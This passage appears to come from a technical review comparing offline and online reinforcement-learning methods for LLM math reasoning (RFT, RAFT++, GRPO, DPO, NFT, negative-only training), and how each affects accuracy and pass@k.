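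In the comparison between G2D and plain DPO, which doesn't depend on GRPO, the warm-up added 6 points on Qwen. But the warm-up is itself online training. G2D in effect refreshes the data once, after 150 updates, so its success supports semi-online training as much as training on a fixed set.

### Which pairs are informative?

Verma and Ravindran attribute the benefit of the warm-up to how informative the pairs are, not how many there are. They argue that a problem the model solves in about half its attempts should give a more useful contrast than one it almost always or almost never solves. A short warm-up would bring more problems into this middle range, but a long one would leave the model always solving many of them.

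Their measurements do little to support this. The number of pairs stayed between 680 and 708 at every $K$, so the experiment could hardly show whether the number of pairs matters. A further test, which removed 28 of the 708 pairs and lowered the score by 0.6 points, has the same limitation. The share of usable problems in the middle range, where 3 to 5 of 8 answers are correct, also barely moved, from 33.9% with no warm-up to 36.3% at $K = 150$ and 32.8% at $K = 300$. The share was lowest at $K = 300$, yet the model trained on those pairs scored 59.2%, three points more than without a warm-up.

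Verma and Ravindran report a correlation of 0.37 between this share and accuracy, and 0.25 for a related measure based on entropy. With only six values of $K$, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation is also positive only because of $K = 150$. Across the other five values in their tables, it is about -0.75.

At least part of the gain may have a less interesting explanation. The warmed-up model was trained under the 384-token limit, so it may have learned to write short, complete answers, and the pairs may have passed this habit on. In the paper's example of a pair from $K = 150$, the rejected answer breaks off before it states a result. Verma and Ravindran offer a similar explanation for Llama. Before the warm-up, the verifier could not read about 30% of Llama's answers, including some with sound reasoning, so the pairs contained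 false labels that more training gradually removed.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which varied the number of pairs, gives better evidence that a few good pairs can replace many. DPO on 5,000 pairs, chosen for a large difference in the quality of the reasoning, matched and sometimes beat DPO on the full 16,500. The most reliable criterion for choosing pairs was how coherently the steps of each answer followed from one another. G2D, by contrast, judges how informative a pair is only by how often the model solves the problem. *G-Zero* (2026), which trains on open-ended tasks with no verifier, keeps pairs with a *small* difference in quality, on the grounds that a model learns little from differences it can already detect. Developers do not yet have an agreed rule for choosing a single training set.

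## Fresh answers or wrong answers: which accounts for the gap

In the DGO experiments, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on stored answers gained less than half as much on MATH as online GRPO did. Unlike offline RFT, GRPO trains on fresh answers and also learns from wrong ones, which could explain the gap. The table sorts the main methods by these two differences.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
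|---|---|---|
| Stale answers | RFT on a fixed set, DGO | DPO on a fixed set, offline GRPO, PCL loss, FPA |
| Fresh answers | Online RFT, RAFT, RAFT++ | GRPO, DAPO, PPO, Reinforce, Reinforce-Rej, NFT, online DPO |

RAFT++ is a variant of rejection sampling, Reinforce-Rej is a variant of Reinforce, and NFT is a form of imitation that also learns from wrong answers. Methods that refresh their answers only occasionally, such as iterative DPO and OAPL, fall between the two rows in the right-hand column.

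Going from offline RFT to online GRPO takes two steps across this table. If $a$ is accuracy, then

$$a_{\text{fresh, both}} - a_{\text{stale, correct}} = \big(a_{\text{fresh, correct}} - a_{\text{stale, correct}}\big) + \big(a_{\text{fresh, both}} - a_{\text{fresh, correct}}\big).$$

The first bracket is what fresh answers add, and the second is what wrong answers add. Going through the top right corner instead may split the gap differently, because wrong answers may help more when they are fresh. A complete test would train the same model in all four ways. The main studies each cover at most three cells, so their results have to be combined.

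### Fresh answers when only correct ones count

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, was an early attempt to separate the two effects. It writes the gradient of every method in the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t c(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the answers and $c$ is the weight on each token. RFT and online RFT both set $c$ to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so they differ only in $\mathcal{D}$. GRPO uses the same $\mathcal{D}$ as online RFT but a different $c$.

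DeepSeek trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RFT, online RFT and GRPO, and tested it on two benchmarks. RFT and online RFT did about equally well early in training, but online RFT was clearly ahead later, as one would expect if answers go stale gradually, since at first the current model writes much the same answers as the starting model. GRPO did better than online RFT. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, without the final scores needed to calculate how much each step contributed. Its best-known scores, 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO alone.

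Online RFT differs from RFT only in using fresh answers, but GRPO differs from online RFT in two ways. GRPO puts negative weights on wrong answers, and it uses graded scores from a reward model instead of a rule that marks each answer right or wrong. The reward model was trained on that rule's marks. GRPO's lead over online RFT could therefore come from either difference. DeepSeek had some evidence that finer scores help, because GRPO improved further when the reward model scored each step of an answer separately.

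DGO's stored answers worked about as well as GRPO, but the runs were short. DeepSeek's curves suggest that stored answers would have compared less well with GRPO in a longer run.

### Rejection sampling on fresh answers

Xiong and colleagues tested more carefully what wrong answers add. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems from NuminaMath and was then trained on them in mini-batches of 512. That makes two updates per iteration if the 512 are problems, or at most eight if they are answers, so no answer was more than a few updates old.

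RAFT imitates the correct answers in each batch and ignores the rest. RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and the clip from GRPO, so a token in a correct answer contributes

$$\min\big(\rho,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big).$$

Because RAFT++ never gives an answer negative weight, only the clip's upper limit has any effect. Adding the ratio without the clip made RAFT worse, probably because the ratio multiplies the gradient, so training most strongly reinforces the tokens whose probability has already risen most.

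The group trained two models and tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method. The table gives average percent accuracy across MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | – |
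| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, achieving 99% and 95% of GRPO's gain. Plain RAFT achieved 88% and 84%. Two of the methods that use wrong answers, PPO and Reinforce, scored below RAFT++ on both models.

RAFT and RAFT++ sample new answers at every iteration, just as GRPO does, so this study compares only methods that use fresh or nearly fresh answers. It shows that wrong answers add little among these methods. It doesn't test training on a fixed set of answers, so it can't show that online training is unnecessary, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that rejection sampling is enough without it.

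The low starting score also inflates RAFT's and RAFT++'s shares of GRPO's gain. Xiong and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen model at 41.3% on MATH-500, with answers sampled at temperature 1.0. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.0% for the same model on the same test. After GRPO, the two groups' scores were almost the same, at 81.3% and 80.4%. Much of the gain in the first study therefore probably came from learning to answer in a readable form and to sample less erratically, which any of these methods can teach. Measured from 69.0%, RAFT's share of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 would fall from 90% to about 68%, while RAFT++'s would still be 91%. This is only a rough correction, since the groups tested their models under different conditions.

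### Why GRPO overtakes

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed sharply after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually passed it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to entropy, which fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models. Training a model on its own correct answers makes it sample those answers more often, so it is trained on them again and soon produces little else.

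If this explanation is right, keeping entropy up by other means should help RAFT++ even without training on wrong answers. The group tested this on Llama by raising the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28, as in DAPO. Entropy became more stable, and the modified RAFT++ did better than the original late in training. At least part of the benefit of wrong answers therefore comes from preserving entropy, and developers can get some of that benefit by raising the clip limit instead.

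The group also examined why GRPO did better than plain Reinforce, which uses wrong answers too. Reinforce weights each answer by its raw reward, 1 or -1. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four without raising that of any specific alternative, while GRPO gives them all zero advantage. Such groups are common when the model is weak. At a success rate of 13%, Llama's average before training, they make up 57% of groups of four.

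Xiong and colleagues trained Llama with Reinforce, removing different kinds of problems from the training data, and tracked the training reward. Dropping problems whose answers were all wrong improved the reward greatly, while dropping those whose answers were all correct did little. Dropping both kinds, a method they call Reinforce-Rej, gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy. Also dividing the rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from ignoring problems with only wrong answers, not from its normalisation.

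One result from the same experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Another variant subtracted each group's mean reward without removing any problems. Like GRPO, it ignores problems for which every sampled answer is wrong, yet it didn't improve the reward, and the model drifted further from its starting point. One possible reason is that removing problems also reduces the number of answers over which the loss is averaged, which gives the remaining ones more weight. Another is that subtracting the mean changes the weights in groups with both correct and wrong answers. With one correct answer in four, Reinforce-Rej gives weights of +1 and -1, while subtracting the mean gives +1.5 and -0.5. The experiments show that wrong answers to problems the model never solves can do harm in plain Reinforce, but it remains unclear how much of GRPO's success comes from avoiding this.

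### Adding wrong answers to imitation

Chen and colleagues designed NFT, short for Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, to add wrong answers to rejection sampling while changing as little else as possible. Suppose that the sampling model $\mu$ solves a problem with probability $p$. Its answers are then a mixture of correct ones, from a distribution $\mu^+$, and wrong ones, from $\mu^-$:

$$\mu = p\,\mu^+ + (1-p)\,\mu^-.$$

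RFT trains the model $\pi_\theta$ to match $\mu^+$. Replacing $\mu^+$ with $\pi_\theta$ in the equation gives an implied distribution of wrong answers, $(\mu - p\,\pi_\theta)/(1-p)$. NFT fits this distribution to the wrong answers by ordinary maximum likelihood. It does not need a second network, because training the implied distribution changes $\pi_\theta$.

With $\rho = \pi_\theta/\mu$, the contribution of a wrong answer is

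$$\log\frac{1-p\,\rho}{1-p}.$$

At the first update $\rho$ is 1, and the slope of this expression is $-p/(1-p)$. In the running example, 2 of the 8 answers are correct, so $p$ is 0.25 and the slope, which is the weight on each wrong answer, is $-1/3$. Each correct answer has a weight of 1. Chen and colleagues then multiply the weights by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1.73 here, to emphasise hard problems. This gives +1.73 and -0.58, the same weights as in GRPO. They prove that the two methods have the same gradient whenever the answers are completely fresh, so GRPO is then equivalent to imitation with a term for wrong answers and extra weight on hard problems.

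The team trained two Qwen models for about 5,000 updates, using the same data and software for every method. The scores are average percentages across six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Online RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

On the smaller model, online RFT trailed GRPO by only 1.2 points, much as in the study by Xiong and colleagues, but it trailed NFT by 3.4. On the larger model, it trailed NFT by 6.4 points. Online RFT, which trains only on correct answers, still achieved 78% of NFT's gain there, but the remainder is too large to ignore. The gap also widened faster during the larger model's training. Chen and colleagues suggest that large models can already produce most of the correct solutions and have more to gain from correcting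 mistakes. This is a guess, because the study tested only one model of each size, and only the smaller one was specialised in mathematics.

Some of NFT's advantage may come from emphasising hard problems. Chen and colleagues found that this clearly worked better than weighting all problems equally, which matches the DGO result. They also found that penalising wrong answers too heavily reduces accuracy. NFT's formula increases the penalty on a wrong answer as that answer becomes more likely, and accuracy was better when they capped the penalty at its initial level.

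### The disagreement over DPO

In the study by Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO scored 7.5 points below GRPO, even though iterative DPO uses wrong answers. Lanchantin and colleagues found no real difference between online DPO and GRPO on mathematics. The NFT study provides a third comparison. The table's last column is an average over each study's own benchmarks.

| | Starting model | Code for DPO and GRPO | DPO minus GRPO, points |
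|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | separate | -7.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, NFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | shared | -0.6 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | shared | +0.2 |

The starting model is an unlikely explanation, because DPO did about as well as GRPO in the NFT study, which used the same model as Xiong and colleagues.

How often the model generates new training answers could matter. Pang and colleagues trained in rounds of several thousand updates, with new answers generated only between rounds. If Xiong and colleagues did the same for iterative DPO, it would have trained on much older answers than GRPO did. The gap between refreshes would also have been far longer than the 100 updates that did no harm in the runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

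Differences in code may also explain the gap. Xiong and colleagues ran their other methods in a framework called verl, but for DPO they used separate code by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025). That code pairs the highest-scoring answer to each problem with the lowest-scoring one. With a verifier, this means one correct and one wrong answer, as in the runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, so the choice of pairs probably doesn't explain the gap. The card for the models released with this code, *Online-DPO-R1*, describes iterative DPO as comparable to PPO on five benchmarks, but in Xiong and colleagues' later study DPO was 3.7 points behind PPO.

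Tuning may have favoured the other methods. Lanchantin and colleagues had to adjust the optimiser and keep replacing the reference model to make DPO stable on mathematics. Xiong and colleagues list batch sizes and the learning rate among the settings they tuned, and say the reference is usually the initial model. An old reference can limit a model's improvement even when its answers are fresh, as Zhang and Zhang found for two related losses.

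DPO trailed GRPO by 14.3 points on Minerva Math, compared with 5.3 on MATH-500 and 2.9 on OlympiadBench, so Minerva Math accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gap. In the NFT study, however, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on Minerva Math. The earlier DPO run may have had a problem specific to that benchmark, such as with the format of its answers.

Only runs that change one factor at a time could separate these explanations. The two comparisons with shared code deserve more weight, though, and both suggest that DPO with reasonably fresh answers does about as well as GRPO on mathematics.

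### Training on wrong answers alone

The experiments so far start from correct answers and add wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, also tested training on wrong answers alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on fresh answers to 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem. One run only raised the probability of correct answers, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

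| | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted Reinforce | 76.6 | 96.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced 95% of GRPO's gain in pass@1 (single-try accuracy) on MATH, and training on correct answers alone produced 83%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so the benefits of the two kinds of answer evidently overlap heavily, and whichever kind is added second appears to contribute little. Wrong answers can therefore be very informative on their own even though they add little to RAFT++.

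Training on correct answers alone reduced pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points, while training on wrong answers alone left it unchanged. After training on correct answers, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved within 256 tries. The pattern on AIME 2025 was similar, but the difference was only three problems out of 30. Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can't show this loss. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported that GRPO improved the answer a model gives most often without improving pass@k, and the experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that reinforcing correct answers is one cause.

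The reason lies in how each update treats the tokens that the model did not sample. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. Let $\pi_s$ be the probability of the sampled token and $\pi_v$ that of some other token. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, an update on a correct answer changes the logits in proportion to

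$$+\pi_s(1-\pi_s)\ \text{for the sampled token},\qquad -\pi_v\pi_s\ \text{for every other token},$$

and an update on a wrong answer does the opposite. Suppose the next token is 7 with probability 0.6, 6 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.1, and that both 7 and 2 can lead to a correct solution. If the model samples 7 and succeeds, the logit of 7 rises by 0.24, while that of 6 falls by 0.18 and that of 2 by 0.06. The model has become less likely to find the alternative solution. If it samples 6 and fails, the logit of 6 falls by 0.21, while that of 7 rises by 0.18 and that of 2 by 0.03. Both good options gain, in proportion to how plausible the model already found them.

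Training on wrong answers lowers their probability and raises that of other answers, so it helps only if those other answers are better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen models. When they trained only on wrong answers, their model learned even from problems where every sampled answer was wrong, but Xiong and colleagues found that such problems harmed the training of a small Llama model. When a model rarely solves a problem, its next most plausible answer is probably wrong too.

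In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length, turned off. Training on wrong answers alone brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement, apparently because it reinforced whatever the model was already doing most. However, the model had the skill before this training, so the experiment tests how well each method uncovers an existing ability rather than how well it teaches a new one.

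The group recommends weighted Reinforce, which trains on both correct and wrong answers but multiplies the weight of correct ones by 0.1. In the running example, each of the 2 correct answers gets +0.1 and each of the 6 wrong ones gets -1. Weighted Reinforce matched or slightly beat GRPO at both ends of the table, although the differences at pass@1 are only 0.3 points.

### Wrong answers that have gone stale

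With fresh sampling, training stops penalizing a mistake once the model no longer makes it, because the mistake no longer appears among the samples. Zhu and colleagues count this among the main strengths of their method. Wrong answers in a stored set remain there even after the model stops producing them, so the loss has to limit the penalty, as the PCL loss does.

Wrong answers can still be valuable in a stored set if the training method can identify which part of each is wrong. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, together with solutions. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on these solutions, then sampled answers from the fine-tuned models. Training on the models' own correct answers worked as well as doubling the number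 of problems and solutions from the stronger models. Adding more correct answers to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the results worse.

Some researchers blame faulty or irrelevant steps in answers that happen to end correctly, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) teaches the model to imitate. To check this, they inserted more such steps into otherwise correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had generated the original ones.

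Ordinary DPO, which contrasts whole correct and wrong answers, brought no improvement over the fine-tuned model. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for the step where each wrong answer went wrong, by having the model complete the solution several times from each step and estimating how often it succeeded. If the model usually succeeds from the first two steps but hardly ever from the third, the third step is the mistake. The rejected half of the DPO pair then ends at that step, so training does not penalize what came after it. Training this way was as effective as having eight times as many problems and solutions.

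An eightfold increase in data reduces errors only modestly. The group estimates that the error rate falls with the amount of data $D$ as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Eight times the data therefore cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, while twice the data cuts them by about 10% and 3%. The method also requires many extra completions to locate the mistakes. Even so, on stored answers, the difference between using wrong answers well and using them badly was larger than the benefit of RFT.

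Later results are more favorable to ordinary DPO but don't overturn the main point. In offline experiments by Oh and colleagues, DPO clearly beat RFT on one of three models, and FPA beat RFT on all three. Offline RFT can therefore fall short of GRPO partly because it ignores wrong answers, and better offline losses close some of that gap without fresh samples.

Researchers now also study which wrong answers are most useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. It proposes using a method called reverse GRPO to train a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using those answers to improve the original model. If this works widely, developers could obtain useful mistakes without waiting for the model in training to make them.

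## How the starting model and the difficulty of the problems change the result

A model can usually produce plenty of wrong answers to a hard problem, but it may not produce any correct ones. This matters most for a stored set, which contains only what the starting model could write. If the starting model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 8 samples include no correct answer is $0.95^8$, or 0.66. Neither RFT nor DPO can use a group with no correct answer, so the problem drops out of the set permanently. For their programming experiment, Ritter and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem from the starting model and removed every problem with no correct answer. The developers of PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 also dropped such problems.

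In online training, the same problem may come up again after the model has improved. If the model now solves it 30% of the time, the chance that eight sampled answers are all wrong is only $0.7^8$, or about 0.06. The starting model would need 56 samples to bring the chance that low.

Part of this advantage comes from repetition alone. Even if the success rate stays at 5%, a model that samples 8 answers on each of three visits to a problem has only a 29% chance of never producing a correct one, and a developer could draw all 24 samples in advance. Only the improvement between visits requires online training. A run also needs several passes through its problems to benefit, which the long run by Khatri and colleagues made but R1-Zero's did not.

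### Giving hard problems more samples

A model needs an average of about 1.1 attempts to produce a correct answer to a problem it solves 90% of the time, and 20 attempts for one it solves 5% of the time. Giving every problem the same number of attempts therefore fills the training data with easy problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GVM, a method that sets the number separately for each problem. GVM first estimates how often the current model solves each problem and how large the resulting gradients are. It then divides the sampling budget to make the combined gradient as precise as possible.

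A simplified calculation shows how such a division works. Suppose problem $i$ gets $n_i$ attempts, the model solves it with probability $p_i$, and its correct answers give gradients of typical size $g_i$. About $n_i p_i$ correct answers survive, so the variance of their average gradient is roughly $g_i^2/(n_i p_i)$. For a fixed total number of attempts, the sum of these variances is smallest when

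$$n_i \propto \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

If the gradients are equally large, a problem with a 5% success rate should get 4.2 times as many attempts as one with a 90% rate. Out of 16 attempts, 13 go to the hard problem and 3 to the easy one. Compared with an even split, this lowers the chance of finding no correct answer to the hard problem from 66% to 51%, while the chance for the easy one is still only 0.1%. The shift does almost no harm, but it doesn't help very much. The formula would also give unlimited attempts to problems the model never solves, so a practical version needs a cap.

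Yao and colleagues report that GVM made rejection sampling converge two to four times faster and improved its final accuracy, and that it helped GRPO in similar ways. GVM also averages over the correct answers to each problem before averaging over problems, so easy problems get no extra weight. DGO makes much the same correction with stored answers.

Developers can also draw more samples for harder problems when building an offline dataset. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier approach that keeps sampling from a fixed model until each problem has a set number of correct answers. Collecting four correct answers takes 80 attempts on average at a success rate of 5%, but 4,000 at 0.1%. Enough sampling can supply correct answers to moderately hard problems, but not to those the starting model practically never solves. Online training would have a more fundamental advantage if it could solve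 those problems.

### The evidence that it cannot

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current online training doesn't enable models to solve problems that their base models can't. For mathematics, they compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, giving both up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva Math, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

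Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more reliably, but only solutions the base model could already find. If so, a large enough stored sample of the base model's outputs would in principle contain everything the model could learn from online training, although collecting it might take far more compute.

With so many attempts, a model might succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses that reached the right answer on the hardest problems, those the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On AIME, they found at least one sound argument for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model and four of six for the trained model. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. Guessing doesn't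 explain most of the base models' successes that took many attempts, although the AIME sample is tiny.

Another experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B over 450 GRPO updates on competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives accuracy in percent on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Updates | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
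| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the Omni-MATH problems, the first 150 updates produced 82% of the gain in single-try accuracy, while the number of problems solved within 256 tries fell by only about 7. The next 300 updates added 3.2 points to single-try accuracy, and the number solved within 256 tries fell by another 36. But on MATH-500, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose slightly at first.

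Yue and colleagues also compared six online algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. On MATH-500, the models trained with all six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, and on the held-out Omni-MATH problems three of the six did. None gained more than six problems on either test. These results support the claim that online training does little to widen the range of problems a model can solve, but not the stronger claim that it always narrows that range. How much the range narrows seems to depend on how long the training lasts.

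Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. Generating 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@128, but they stopped that run after 220 updates, so the improvement could be due to the shorter training.

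Yue and colleagues' other argument relies on *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more likely answers. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model could have written them. But two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare but decisive step. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with probability 0.001 raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, even though the base model would produce that token only once in a thousand attempts.

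### Training that improves both ends

By contrast, Ritter and colleagues found that both GRPO and OAPL, their method for learning from older answers, raised average pass@k in their mathematics experiments for every $k$ from 1 to 256. On one competition, HMMT November 2025, OAPL's lead over the starting model grew as $k$ increased.

The two studies began from very different models. Ritter and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had already learned to reason at length. Their result shows that more reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's range, but not that it can give a pretrained model abilities it lacked. Answer length may also matter, because the runs capped answers at 16,384 tokens. If the starting model often ran past this cap, learning to finish sooner would raise pass@k at every $k$. Ritter and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best single-try accuracy on the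 test problems, which slightly favours the trained models.

The groups disagree even about a single model, DeepCoder. It is a programming model trained with a variant of GRPO, starting from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's solutions. Yue and colleagues found the familiar pattern, in which the starting model catches up at large $k$, while Ritter and colleagues report that DeepCoder stayed ahead. However, Ritter and colleagues sampled only 20 answers per problem, which may be too few for the starting model to catch up.

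### Problems gained and problems lost

Training could also produce some new successes even when pass@256 falls overall. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that most updates can't improve this measure. Raising a problem's success rate from 5% to 50% greatly improves accuracy, but pass@256 was already above 99.99%. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% hardly affects accuracy, but lifts pass@256 from 23% to 40%. Ordinary training mostly brings the first kind of improvement. It also keeps concentrating probability on solutions that were already likely, so rare solutions disappear.

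They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight answers per problem. Problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight made up 16% of the training weight at first and 64% by the end. Over the last three quarters of training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The later updates in Yue and colleagues' run showed the same pattern.

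Chen and colleagues followed individual problems and found that some the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others stopped being solved. They take the newly solved problems as evidence of new ability, but some of these gains could be luck. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training.

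In a second experiment, which is harder to attribute to luck, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on hard benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. However, when every answer in a group is wrong, updates can only lower the probability of those answers. Zhu and colleagues had already found that training on wrong answers alone preserves pass@256, so the benefit could come from not reinforcing correct answers as much as from the choice of problems.

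*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method that protects problems the starting model rarely solves, and attributes most of the method's advantage to not losing them. Small tests are of little use for settling whether reinforcement learning expands a model's range. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes decisively that it does not, but the drop in pass@64 that supports this, from 66.7% to 63.3%, is a single problem out of 30.

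### What reward adds beyond sharpening

Researchers often say that reinforcement learning merely "sharpens" the starting model, which can mean two things. In the strict sense, sharpening makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the correct one with probability 0.3 and another wrong one with probability 0.1. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 0.94, 0.06 and less than 0.001, so the model becomes more confident and less accurate. A verifier would reward the correct answer, even though the model is more likely to give the first wrong one.

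Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested strict sharpening on Qwen3-4B-Base using power sampling, which draws whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME, but that may partly reflect the sampler, because the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22% under the 8,192-token limit.

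*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares two uses of reinforcement learning, one to sharpen the model's distribution and one to earn a reward for solving the task. On three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, sharpening alone was unstable and gave limited gains, while adding the task reward gave larger and more reliable ones. These results count against sharpening in the strict sense as the explanation for those gains, but they are compatible with the claim by Yue and colleagues that training raises the probability of correct answers the model could already produce.

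Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tokens responsible for the GRPO-trained model's improvement over the base model. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely tokens. If these differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. On 120 AIME problems, this mixture scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model, so it recovered 90.5% of the gain.

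The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. Most of the rest depended on later token choices. Using the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed gave a score of only 14.7%, so it mattered which tokens the trained model chose, not just that it committed to one.

The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Higher accuracy evidently doesn't require losing as much variety as GRPO causes models to lose. The mixture isn't a practical replacement, because it runs both models for every token. Saying that "the base model could already do it" can also mislead, because changing a few decisions nearly doubled the average length of the base model's answers, from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens, and changed the course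 of its reasoning.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that getting better at familiar steps can also let a model solve new problems. Suppose a solution requires 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.9%. If training on easier problems raises the probability per step to 0.8, pass@256 rises to 95%. A stored set with only the starting model's answers would probably contain no correct solution to this problem, but an online run could start to learn from the problem once the steps had become more reliable.

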